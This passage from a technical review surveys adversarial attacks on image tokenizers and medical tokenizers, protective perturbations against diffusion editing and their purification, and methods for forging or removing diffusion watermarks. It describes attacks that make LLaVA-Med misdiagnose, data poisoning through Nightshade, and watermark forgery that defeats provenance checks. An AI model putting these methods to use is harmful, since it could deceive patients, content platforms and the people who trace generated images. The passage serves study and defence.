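Fine-tuning at 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by nine percentage points, and an attack at 4/255 still makes the model misclassify more than half of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Fine-tuning at 16/255 gives worse results than fine-tuning at 12/255 in every column.

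The gains carry over to tasks not used in the fine-tuning. On three sets of questions about images, the multimodal model with the original tokenizer averaged 66.9 per cent without an attack and 6.4 per cent at 4/255. With the tokenizer fine-tuned at 8/255, it averaged 59.1 and 39.4 per cent.

Training the whole classifier on labelled attacks protected that one task better but damaged the tokenizer for other uses. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put this tokenizer into FuseLIP, its accuracy on one image-retrieval task fell from 71.8 to 15.2 per cent without any attack. The same table lists 60.4 per cent for encoder-only fine-tuning, but that figure matches the appendix's results for a smaller FuseLIP model. The table may therefore mix model sizes, which makes the size of encoder-only fine-tuning's advantage uncertain, but such a mix-up would not explain a drop as large as the one to 15.2 per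 cent.

They also report that after fine-tuning at 8/255, label-free attacks of up to 4/255 changed none of TiTok's tokens. Other attacks can still change the tokens at that budget. FuseLIP receives an image only as tokens, and AutoAttack at 4/255 cut its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.6 to 48.8 per cent. The attack must therefore have changed tokens in at least 40.8 per cent of the images, and the label-free search failed to find those changes.

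UniTok's results show a similar failure. After fine-tuning at 12/255, its ImageNet accuracy under the label-free attack was 53.0 per cent at both 2/255 and 4/255, slightly above its accuracy without an attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists an attack's failure to improve with a larger budget among the signs of an ineffective search. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 36.5 per cent at 2/255 and 25.6 per cent at 4/255.

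A codebook may not help at all without training on altered images. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) added small trainable modules to four fixed encoders for chest X-rays. A module with a 128-entry codebook, trained only on clean images, lost performance under every attack and corruption they tried. A module without a codebook, trained on clean and altered images, performed better for most encoders than its counterpart that was not trained for attacks. But the codebook module adds the unrounded features back after rounding, so a small shift can bypass the codebook. This makes the experiment weak evidence about tokenizers in which everything passes through the rounding step.

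### Path-dependent failure in medical tokenizers

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* that the damage from an attack depends on how a system uses the tokens. On the reconstruction path, the decoder turns the tokens back into an image, and a classifier diagnoses that image. On the token path, a simple classifier uses the codebook vectors directly. The failures are path-dependent because an attack can ruin the diagnosis on one path and leave it largely intact on the other.

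The experiments covered four tokenizers. VQ-16 has one learned codebook, and UniTok splits each vector among eight codebooks. MedITok has the same architecture as UniTok but was trained on medical images. FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the vector at fixed thresholds. The images were 256 chest X-rays, 256 retinal photographs and 256 close-ups of skin lesions.

The supervised attack used the correct diagnosis and gradients through the tokenizer, decoder and image classifier. The label-free attack pushed each vector towards the nearest cell boundary and then beyond it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the three kinds of image at a budget of 2/255. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the attack has reversed the ranking.

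| Tokenizer | Reconstruction: clean | Supervised | Label-free | Tokens: clean | Supervised | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

The supervised attack made diagnosis fail on the reconstruction path for every tokenizer. The opposite pattern was strong only in MedITok, although UniTok's token path also fell below chance, to 0.409, at 8/255. MedITok had the best token-path result on clean images and the worst under the label-free attack, so training on medical images did not make it more robust. The comparison can't show that medical training caused the weakness, because it includes only one pair of matching architectures and their training may have differed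 in other ways.

The token path is also less safe than its results under the supervised attack suggest. The attack targeted the classifier that reads decoded images, so the results show only that its perturbations transferred poorly to the token classifier. AutoAttack's success against FuseLIP shows that an attacker with labels can succeed by targeting a model that reads tokens directly.

To test whether changed tokens cause the harm, Loughzali and colleagues ran a second label-free attack that stopped rewarding movement once a vector had crossed its boundary. It changed 99.3 per cent of MedITok's tokens and left the token path's AUC at 0.868. The full attack changed 98.6 per cent, but it moved the vectors more than twice as far and cut the AUC to 0.239. A likely reason is that a short move across the boundary lands on a neighbouring entry with similar content, while a longer move reaches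 an unrelated one. Distance alone doesn't predict the harm either, since VQ-16's vectors also moved about twice as far under the full attack but its token path was barely harmed. VQ-16's quantizer ignores vector length, so some of that movement may have had no effect.

The same attack worked on LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that uses MedITok. At 8/255, only 1 per cent of its previously correct answers about image type or body part were still correct, compared with 98 per cent under random noise that changed three-quarters of the tokens. Among the images it had previously judged correctly, LLaVA-Med reported disease in all seven healthy retinas and called all six malignant lesions benign. The attacker used neither the questions nor the language model's gradients. The test covered only 20 images of each kind, and LLaVA-Med was already unreliable on chest X-rays, answering that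 none of the 20 showed pneumonia.

### Defences under approximated gradients

None of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tried repaired both paths completely. Against the label-free attack at 8/255, adding random noise to the input raised the AUC on MedITok's token path from 0.104 to 0.828, but did almost nothing for VQ-16 or FSQ. Fine-tuning the decoder raised the AUC on MedITok's reconstruction path from 0.697 to 0.869, but could not affect the token path, which doesn't use the decoder. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the AUC on MedITok's token path only to 0.125. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on only 128 images, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used all of ImageNet, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence works at full scale.

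They then attacked the defended models with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a method from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real model forwards, but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that lacks a useful derivative. The straight-through estimator is a simple case. The gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many iterations can still produce a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences published at one conference relied on unusable gradients, and broke six of the seven completely.

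The fine-tuned tokenizers kept AUCs of 0.858 to 0.996 on the reconstruction path when attacked with perturbations made for the undefended versions. An adaptive attack using BPDA reduced the AUC to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ, which kept between 0.014 and 0.781 on retinas and skin lesions. The apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not adapting to the defence.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the defences had only hidden the gradient. But BPDA also used a different objective, a classification loss on the decoded image. The encoder fine-tuned against the label-free objective still resisted attacks that used the label-free objective, with average AUCs of 0.800 to 0.915. The defences may never have covered supervised attacks, which had already reduced the undefended tokenizers' performance to almost zero. Testing each defended model with both objectives, with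 and without approximated gradients, would distinguish between the two explanations.

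## Attacks on the image encoder of latent diffusion models

A latent diffusion model edits a photograph through its latent code. A perturbation that makes the encoder return the wrong code therefore corrupts every later step of the edit, even if the perturbed photograph looks normal.

People often have good reasons to exploit this weakness. For example, the owner of a portrait or artwork may add a perturbation before publishing it to protect it from editing. The owner is then technically the attacker, and anything a would-be editor does to remove the perturbation is the defence.

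### From a wrong code to a failed edit

A simple image-to-image editor adds noise to the image's latent code and then removes the noise under a new prompt, so errors in the code carry over to the edit. An inpainting editor redraws a masked region to fit the code of the rest of the picture. Fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth train the diffusion model further on a few pictures of one person or style. If the codes of those pictures are wrong, the model learns from the wrong codes and later generates distorted pictures.

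The owner can attack the encoder alone with a latent attack, which moves the image's latent code either away from its original position or towards a target code.

Alternatively, the owner can attack through the denoising network by raising the diffusion model's training loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

Here z_t is a noisy version of the protected picture's code E(x+δ), ε the noise and c the prompt. This needs the denoiser's weights and much more computation. It also depends on the encoder, because by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the picture is

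$$\nabla_\delta L=J_E^\top\,\nabla_z L$$

where L is the loss and z = E(x+δ). An attack "on the denoiser" can therefore exploit the directions that the encoder stretches.

### PhotoGuard, Glaze, Mist and Nightshade

PhotoGuard introduced an encoder attack and a diffusion attack in 2023. The encoder attack moves an image's latent code towards a target, such as the code of a plain grey image, and the diffusion attack optimises the perturbation through the whole editing process. AdvDM, from the same year, raises the denoising loss at randomly chosen noise levels. Mist combines that loss with a term that pulls the image's code towards that of a fixed pattern.

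Glaze protects artists against imitation by altering an artwork so that its features resemble those of another style. A model fine-tuned on the altered artwork then learns that other style. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes Glaze as an attack on Stable Diffusion's encoder, but Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) say in *DIA* that it uses a separate feature extractor as a stand-in for the encoder.

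Nightshade uses the same kind of alteration to poison training data. It might change pictures of dogs so that their features match those of cats, but keep the caption "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs. Unlike the other three, Nightshade is designed to damage a concept for every user of the model.

### Whether the encoder is the weak component

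*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* applied an existing attack on DreamBooth directly to the latent codes of face photographs to see what happens without the image encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was then fine-tuned on the altered codes. The decoded images had an unexpected change of style but still showed the person, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures much like them. Training the text encoder as well did not change the result.

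The evidence consists of example pictures, and the small budget makes it hard to interpret. Each number in the code could move by at most 16/255, or about 0.06, whereas Stable Diffusion scales its codes to a standard deviation of about 1. An attack through the encoder can probably move them much further. The denoiser may therefore have withstood the direct attack only because the shifts were small. The earlier experiment weakens this objection, because the denoiser still made reasonable predictions when direct attacks on codes had nearly ten times the pixel budget.

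Xue and Chen (2024) tested the same idea in *Pixel is a Barrier* by attacking diffusion models that work on pixels and have no encoder. The methods that disrupt latent diffusion models had little effect on these models. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* includes a similar test on 200 pictures. The differences between clean and attacked pictures grew in the middle of the network's upsampling half and shrank again before the output. This may be because shortcut connections carry less-disturbed features from the early layers to the late ones.

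If most of the amplification happens in the encoder, attacking it alone should work about as well as attacking the whole pipeline. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared PhotoGuard's two attacks on 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the originals was 14.75 dB under the encoder attack and 14.71 dB under the diffusion attack. The encoder attack did slightly better on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance (0.584 against 0.552). It took 8 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory per picture, while the diffusion attack took 212 seconds and 30.8 gigabytes.

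The denoiser may still matter. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) targets the denoiser's deepest features, which carry much of a picture's meaning. The attack alternates between training the layers that produce them on the protected picture and adjusting the perturbation to raise the loss again. A version that trains only two sets of attention weights in those layers gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons with earlier methods. But the perturbation still enters through the encoder, so both components may contribute to the result.

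### DIA: disrupting diffusion inversion

Some image-editing methods start with diffusion inversion, which runs the diffusion model backwards from an image's latent code to estimate the starting noise that would have generated it. They then run the model forwards with a changed prompt. An error at one step affects all later ones. Hong and colleagues argue that earlier protections don't exploit this, because PhotoGuard's encoder attack considers only the starting code and AdvDM considers noise levels one at a time.

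They propose two objectives. DIA-PT maximises the distance that inversion moves the code:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\mathrm{Inv}(E(x+\delta))-E(x+\delta)\|^2$$

where Inv is the complete inversion. DIA-R inverts the picture, regenerates it from the estimated noise, and maximises the difference between the result and the protected picture. Both pass gradients back through the steps one at a time, which keeps memory use to 6–7 gigabytes.

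Tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 700 pictures, using nine combinations of inversion and editing method, measured how well the edit preserved the parts of the picture it should have left alone. The average was 24.4 dB without protection, 19.7 with PhotoGuard, 19.6 with AdvDM, 18.2 with DIA-PT and 16.3 with DIA-R. Lower figures mean more disruption.

DIA's advantage depends on the editor and the number of steps it uses. For the simplest combination, an encoder attack called PID reduced the match between edit and prompt more than either DIA method did. In two combinations that use an editor called Prompt-to-Prompt, no protection reduced the match noticeably. On 140 pictures, increasing the editor's steps from 20 to 1,000 raised background preservation under DIA-R from 17.5 to 19.9 dB. PhotoGuard's figure at 1,000 steps was 19.5 dB, so it was slightly more disruptive than DIA-R by this measure.

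Purification removed nearly all of the effect. With the simplest editor, background preservation was 23.8 dB for unprotected pictures and 18.8 dB for those protected with DIA-R. Noisy upscaling, which adds noise and then redraws the picture with an upscaling model, raised the DIA-R figure to 22.9 dB. After the same step, every other method tested scored between 22.8 and 23.0 dB.

### One perturbation for every picture

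Optimising a new perturbation for each picture is slow on a phone or an ordinary computer. Lee and colleagues instead train a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the owner can add to any picture. Training uses 10,000 captioned pictures, and protecting a picture afterwards takes one addition.

The pattern makes the diffusion model treat every picture as a chosen target, such as a tiger. Training works on the outputs A_l of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. With target picture x* and prompt c*, it minimises the average over training pairs (x, c) of

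$$\sum_l\|A_l(x+\delta,c^*)-A_l(x^*,c^*)\|^2-\sum_l\|A_l(x+\delta,c)-A_l(x,c)\|^2$$

The first sum makes the protected picture respond to the word "tiger" as a real tiger picture would. The second moves the protected picture's responses to its own caption away from the original responses.

With a budget of 10/255, the universal pattern disrupted edits about as much as PhotoGuard's encoder attack did at 16/255. LPIPS was 0.606 for the pattern and 0.584 for PhotoGuard on generated pictures, and 0.609 and 0.605 on real photographs. An encoder attack that Lee and colleagues adapted into a universal pattern reached only 0.452 on the generated pictures. The encoder's sensitive directions vary from one picture to another, which may be why a single pattern aimed at the encoder does worse.

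The main weakness is that the perturbation is the same for every picture. Anyone with the original and protected versions of one picture can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern almost exactly, then remove it from all the others. Averaging many protected pictures would also reveal the pattern, because it remains while their contents blur together. Lee and colleagues reply that training can produce many different patterns for the same target, but this helps only if owners don't reuse them.

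### Surviving the resize

People share photographs of 10 megapixels or more, and editors shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels before encoding. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) found that this resizing alone defeats most protections.

If a perturbation resembles independent noise in every pixel, shrinking each side of the image by a factor of s averages blocks of about s² pixels, which reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of s. To first order, the shift in the latent code shrinks by the same factor. In a test on 2-megapixel photographs, the disruption of the edit, measured by LPIPS, fell from 0.157 without resizing to 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3, close to that prediction.

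An owner could instead optimise the perturbation on a reduced copy and enlarge it, but then it works well only near that size. Averaging the objective over many sizes protects the middle of the range and neglects the ends. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise the effect at the worst size:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{s}\;\frac{\|E(R_s(x+\delta))-E(R_sx)\|}{\|E(R_sx)\|}$$

where R_s shrinks the picture by a factor s. Computing every size at every step would take too long. Their method, SRIM, keeps a running estimate of the effect at about six sizes and usually works on the one where protection is weakest.

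The table gives the disruption at the worst size for a budget of 4/255, averaged over 160 photographs and two editing instructions. The three editors are versions of FLUX.2 with different denoisers but the same encoder. The results for Mist, the strongest published protection in this comparison, use its encoder term.

| Editor | Mist, averaged over sizes | SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | SRIM |
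|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |

The middle column separates two changes. On the smallest editor, about 70 per cent of the improvement over Mist comes from pushing the code away from its original position instead of towards a target. The rest comes from the worst-size method, the paper's main proposal. SRIM's perturbations are more visible than Mist's at the same budget, with an LPIPS distance from the clean photograph of 0.207 against 0.153. At equal visibility, SRIM still disrupts edits about twice as much as Mist.

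The same protected photographs worked against all three editors, although the largest denoiser is eight times the size of the smallest. Since SRIM never uses the denoiser, this is some of the best evidence that the encoder matters in current models. It also means an owner needs the right encoder but doesn't have to know which of the editors built on it a stranger will use.

Ordinary processing removes much of the effect. In a test on 40 photographs, SRIM's worst-size score on FLUX.2-klein was 0.398. JPEG compression reduced it to 0.150, and noise of 8/255 followed by JPEG reduced it to 0.077. Guo and colleagues correctly call SRIM the strongest method under purification, but Mist scored 0.070 after the same noise and JPEG compression, and the difference has little practical value.

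### What purification recovers

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, studied purification more systematically. They protected pictures with six methods, attacking Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ran 2,100 inpainting tasks. They assumed that the editor has only the protected picture and does not know which method the owner used.

They built two purifiers and trained both on about 2,000 public pictures with added noise. VAE-Trans replaces the encoder E with a new encoder Ẽ that learns to give a noisy picture the code of the clean one:

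$$\min_{\tilde E}\;\|\tilde E(x+\eta)-E(x)\|^2$$

where η is random noise. The original decoder then produces the purified picture. EditorClean uses FLUX.1-fill-dev, an inpainting model with 12 billion parameters. The model receives the protected picture, with some extra noise, as the left half of a double image and draws the same scene without noise on the right. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card, and purifying a picture takes about a minute.

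The table lists the similarity, in decibels, between an edit of the protected picture and the same edit of the original. A higher figure means the protection changed the edit less. GridPure is an earlier purifier that adds a little noise and then removes it, patch by patch. SDS is a less compute-intensive form of denoiser attack, and DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint are protections designed for inpainting.

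| Protection | No purification | JPEG | GridPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 16.11 | 16.88 | 17.52 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 16.08 | 16.84 | 17.87 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 16.41 | 16.38 | 18.53 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 16.51 | 16.99 | 19.14 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 16.58 | 17.66 | 19.32 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 16.47 | 17.30 | 19.35 |
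| None | – | 22.23 | 16.61 | 17.55 | 19.58 |

The last row gives the ceiling for each purifier, measured by how much it changes an edit when there is no perturbation to remove. EditorClean came within half a decibel of that ceiling for SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint. PhotoGuard and Mist, the two protections that move the code towards a target, resisted purification best, at about two decibels below the ceiling. Adding more noise before purification brought both to 18.3 dB, and at a budget of 8/255 both were within 0.2 dB of the ceiling.

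The ceiling also affects how other tests should be judged. Lee and colleagues report that, after GridPure, edits of pictures with their universal pattern still differed considerably from edits of clean pictures, at 17.9 dB. But the table gives only 16.61 dB for *unprotected* pictures after GridPure. The settings differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference Lee and colleagues report could be damage from GridPure rather than an effect of the pattern.

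Purification also restored fine-tuning. In a DreamBooth test on 19 subjects, a classifier recognised the intended subject in 59 per cent of pictures from a model trained on clean photographs. The share fell to 24 per cent with PhotoGuard and 35 per cent with Mist, then rose to 61 per cent for both after EditorClean. In a test of style imitation with three artists, Mist at 8/255 reduced correct style classification from 99.7 to 0.7 per cent, and JPEG compression alone raised it to 90.3 per cent.

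### The mismatch explanation

Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the model that the image's owner attacked and the model that someone else runs on the image. When an attack fails to transfer to a classifier, the picture is unchanged, but a generative model that doesn't react to the perturbation redraws the picture without it, which can remove the perturbation permanently.

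Reconstruction with the attacked autoencoder supports this. Guo and colleagues optimised SRIM's photographs against the FLUX.2 autoencoder, and passing them through that same autoencoder left the disruption at 0.400. IMPRESS, a purifier that makes pictures consistent with their autoencoder reconstructions, also did little in tests by Zhao and colleagues. For five of the six protections, the edits became even less like the clean ones.

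Without purification, the six protections, made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, disrupted version 2.0 about as much. PhotoGuard's figure was 14.66 dB on version 1.5 and 14.20 dB on version 2.0. The two versions have closely related autoencoders, so changing the denoiser apparently doesn't prevent the disruption if the encoder remains vulnerable. SRIM's transfer across the FLUX.2 editors also suggests this.

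It is harder to show that the purifiers work because of mismatch. VAE-Trans changes the encoder, but it also trains the new encoder to ignore noise. EditorClean changes the whole model, but it also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the protection's budget of about 0.063. Either purifier could therefore succeed by ordinary denoising. A test that isolates mismatch would use a different encoder of similar quality, without training it on noisy pictures or adding noise.

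The comparison with GridPure is also weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's higher scores partly to its different architecture. But GridPure came within about half a decibel of its own ceiling for every protection, so it seems to have removed the perturbations at least as thoroughly as EditorClean did. Its scores are low because it damages the picture more.

Zhao and colleagues remade three protections to target Step1X-Edit, an editor whose denoiser is a transformer like EditorClean's. Purification still raised similarity from 17.7–20.1 dB to about 22.8 dB, so the purifier does not need a different type of network from the targeted editor. They also gave protected pictures to commercial editors, including those in ChatGPT and Gemini, and the edits succeeded without purification. They show only examples of these edits, but if the result holds generally, owners who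 protect pictures against Stable Diffusion gain nothing against the tools most people use.

### Protection when the other side moves second

The owner chooses the perturbation first, and the would-be editor then chooses a purifier P:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\min_{P}\;\mathrm{Damage}\big(P(x+\delta)\big)$$

The minimum is taken over every purifier that anyone can use while copies of the picture remain online, including future ones. The owner can't update copies that strangers have already saved. Someone trying to remove the perturbation needs to succeed only once, and can try several purifiers and keep the best-looking result. They can also change the encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* trains one to resist such perturbations.

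An owner can try to make the protection withstand purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* proposes AntiPure, which attacks the purifying diffusion model instead of the editor. Passing gradients through the whole purification takes too much memory (up to 25 gigabytes for five steps of a small model), so AntiPure raises the purifier's denoising loss at single steps. It also strengthens fine detail that the purifier controls poorly and makes the purifier's predictions less dependent on the noise level.

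After purification and DreamBooth training on celebrity photographs, a face recogniser rated the generated faces' similarity to the real person at 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with the best earlier method. Without protection or purification, the similarity was 0.694. More purification made AntiPure more effective, reducing the similarity from 0.636 after 10 rounds to 0.599 after 40, while the earlier Anti-DreamBooth gave weaker protection. The comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs that were purified in the same way, so the purifier itself may have caused some of the effect attributed to AntiPure. AntiPure also needs the purifier's weights, and it aims only to leave flaws that expose a forgery, because the person usually remains recognisable.

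A more basic obstacle is that the original picture always lies within the perturbation budget of the protected one. If the perturbation is invisible, the two look the same, but the original has a normal latent code. Protection therefore works only as long as someone trying to remove it can't find the original or a similar harmless version. Better image models make this search easier. The owner can use a larger perturbation, but at 16/255 the six protections tested by Zhao and colleagues already changed the pictures visibly, with an average LPIPS of almost 0.4.

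Protection can still stop people who put a downloaded photograph straight into an editor with a known encoder, and SRIM makes this more realistic for large photographs. But artists and people at risk from faked pictures cannot rely on the protection to last. Zhao and colleagues recommend it only alongside records of a picture's origin, such as watermarks, and enforcement by the platforms that host or edit pictures.

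## Attacks on watermarks and detectors that rely on the latent map

A watermark for generated pictures is a hidden signal that lets the company behind a generator recognise its own output. Several schemes for latent diffusion models put this signal in the starting noise and read it by running the model backwards. Other detectors need no watermark and measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a picture. Both methods begin by encoding the picture, so a perturbation that changes the latent code can make either method give the wrong result.

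### A signature in the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) introduced the idea of marking the noise from which a picture is generated. The company first applies a Fourier transform to the noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves, and writes concentric rings into the centre of the result. It then transforms the noise back and generates the picture as usual. According to *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024), this kind of mark appears as ordinary variation in the picture, such as the exact arrangement of objects, rather than as faint noise over the pixels.

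Gaussian Shading can also carry a message, such as a user's identity. Stable Diffusion's starting noise for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 16,384 numbers. A typical setting repeats each bit of a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit per number. The company encrypts these bits and uses each to set the sign of one number, whose size remains random. Encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so the noise still follows a normal distribution. The encryption requires a new key for every picture, which *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) describes as a problem for key management.

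### How diffusion inversion reads the mark

Diffusion inversion depends on a sampler called DDIM, which adds no randomness after the starting noise. At noise level t, it estimates the clean code and then moves to the next lower level:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

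Here c is the prompt, ε_θ the predicted noise, and α_t a fixed number that falls as the noise grows. To read a mark, the company encodes the picture and takes the same steps in the opposite direction:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

An exact reversal would need the noise prediction at z_{t+1}, which is not yet known. Inversion uses the prediction at z_t instead and assumes the two are similar. The company usually doesn't know the prompt, so it leaves the prompt empty.

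The recovered noise therefore contains errors that the schemes must tolerate. Tree-Ring checks whether the rings are closer to the expected pattern than chance would explain. Gaussian Shading decrypts the signs, takes a majority vote over the 64 copies of each bit, and counts how many bits match. An unmarked picture matches about 128 of 256 bits by chance. Setting the detection threshold at about 153 matches gives a false alarm rate of one in a thousand.

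This tolerance lets marks survive compression and resizing, but it also helps a forger. If the noise recovered from a forgery has the right sign in only 55 per cent of places, and the errors are independent, a vote among 64 copies gets about 79 per cent of the bits right, well above the threshold.

### Why an outsider can imitate a mark

One starting noise can produce many pictures, depending on the prompt, and inversion should return all of them to about the same noise, so the mapping from pictures to noise is many-to-one. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) infer in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* that each watermark has a region of latent codes that pass verification. A forger only has to move a picture's code into that region.

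To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the codes of 1,000 pictures with one mark and 1,000 without. It separated the two groups perfectly, which proves little on its own because a flat boundary can separate almost any 2,000 points in 16,384 dimensions. The better evidence is that moving an unmarked code across the boundary made the verifier accept it, and moving a marked code the other way removed the mark.

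The forger also needs to find the region without access to the company's model. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to forgery and advises companies to keep their models' weights secret. Müller and colleagues showed that secrecy is not enough. Using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a stand-in, they estimated the noise from which another model had generated a single watermarked picture, then altered unrelated pictures so that their estimated noise matched it.

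After the longest search, the verifier attributed 95 to 100 per cent of the Gaussian Shading forgeries to the victim for all four target models, including FLUX.1, which has a different type of denoiser and a different autoencoder. Tree-Ring forgeries succeeded 99 per cent of the time against the related model SDXL but only 23 per cent against FLUX.1. The altered pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only about 20 dB, so the changes were substantial.

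Separately trained latent spaces are therefore only partly similar. Gaussian Shading repeats each bit, which probably explains why a rough estimate is enough. FLUX.1 has four times as many code numbers, so each bit has 256 copies, and getting the sign right in 52.5 per cent of places would give 79 per cent correct bits.

An older attack averages many watermarked images to reveal a fixed pattern. With 5,000 images, it forged Tree-Ring watermarks in at least 90 per cent of cases but never forged Gaussian Shading watermarks. Keeping the noise normally distributed protects against averaging but not against inversion.

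### Forgery and removal from a single example

The targeted latent attack by Jain and colleagues (April 2025) needs one watermarked picture and an autoencoder, but no denoiser or key. It forges a watermark by altering an unrelated picture so that its latent code is close to that of the watermarked one. To remove a watermark, it moves the watermarked picture's code close to that of a single-colour image.

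They tested 200 pairs of pictures, with marks from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Forgery succeeded in 79 to 94 per cent of cases for Tree-Ring, depending on the model and the strength of the perturbation. It succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent for Gaussian Shading, RingID (a variant of Tree-Ring with more distinguishable keys) and WIND (the two-stage scheme from *Hidden in the Noise*, 2024). Removal worked for 94 to 99 per cent of Tree-Ring marks but only 11 to 70 per cent of Gaussian Shading marks.

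Jain and colleagues attribute this contrast to how much of the noise each watermark uses. Tree-Ring uses only part of the noise. Gaussian Shading uses all of it, so a forger can easily copy enough of the signal, but someone removing the mark has to erase most of it.

Several experimental choices favour the forger. A Tree-Ring forgery counted as a success at a significance level of 0.05, which would also accept about one in 20 unmarked pictures. The marked examples came from simple prompts, because the mark shows up more strongly in plain pictures. The attack used version 1.4's autoencoder throughout, and version 2.0 has a closely related one, so the experiments only weakly test the claim that any autoencoder trained on similar data would work.

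The perturbations are also less faint than the paper suggests. In the mildest forgeries, colour values typically changed by about five levels out of 255, but the largest change in each picture averaged a third of the full range. Removing Tree-Ring marks left pictures at about 20 dB even in the mildest setting.

*Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forge a watermark without searching for a perturbation. The forger has one watermarked picture and public models, doesn't know the watermarking scheme, and knows only that the company's model is a diffusion model. The forger uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to estimate the noise the watermarked picture was generated from. A public regeneration model, usually one designed to sharpen photographs, then redraws a second picture from that noise. The result keeps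 the second picture's content and carries the first one's watermark.

The table gives the ranges across three sets of photographs. For Gaussian Shading, success means the verifier picked the victim out of 1,000 users. For Tree-Ring, it means detection at a threshold that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unmarked pictures. CtrlRegen, designed to remove watermarks by regenerating pictures, usually preserved the forged marks best. The other models are designed to increase a picture's resolution.

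| Model that made the marked picture | Gaussian Shading, CtrlRegen | Gaussian Shading, other models | Tree-Ring, CtrlRegen | Tree-Ring, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 100% | 99–100% | 98–100% | 65–94% |
| Animagine XL | 100% | 99–100% | 84–89% | 30–76% |
| PixArt-Σ | 88–91% | 24–83% | 52–72% | 20–48% |
| FLUX.1 | 95–98% | 31–96% | 6–13% | 2–13% |

The attack by Zhu and colleagues took 4 to 29 seconds per picture, while the search by Müller and colleagues took about 20 minutes on the same hardware. Zhu and colleagues' attack nearly fails against Tree-Ring on FLUX.1, although they call it universal. They also claim success rates of up to 100 per cent and the best image quality. The resolution-raising models achieve both against Gaussian Shading on SDXL and Animagine XL. On PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, CtrlRegen has the highest success rates, but its pictures are visibly degraded.

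### Why forgery is a different harm from removal

Removing a watermark hides where a picture came from, so a fake can pass as a photograph, or someone can claim another person's work. But a missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because many generators don't add one.

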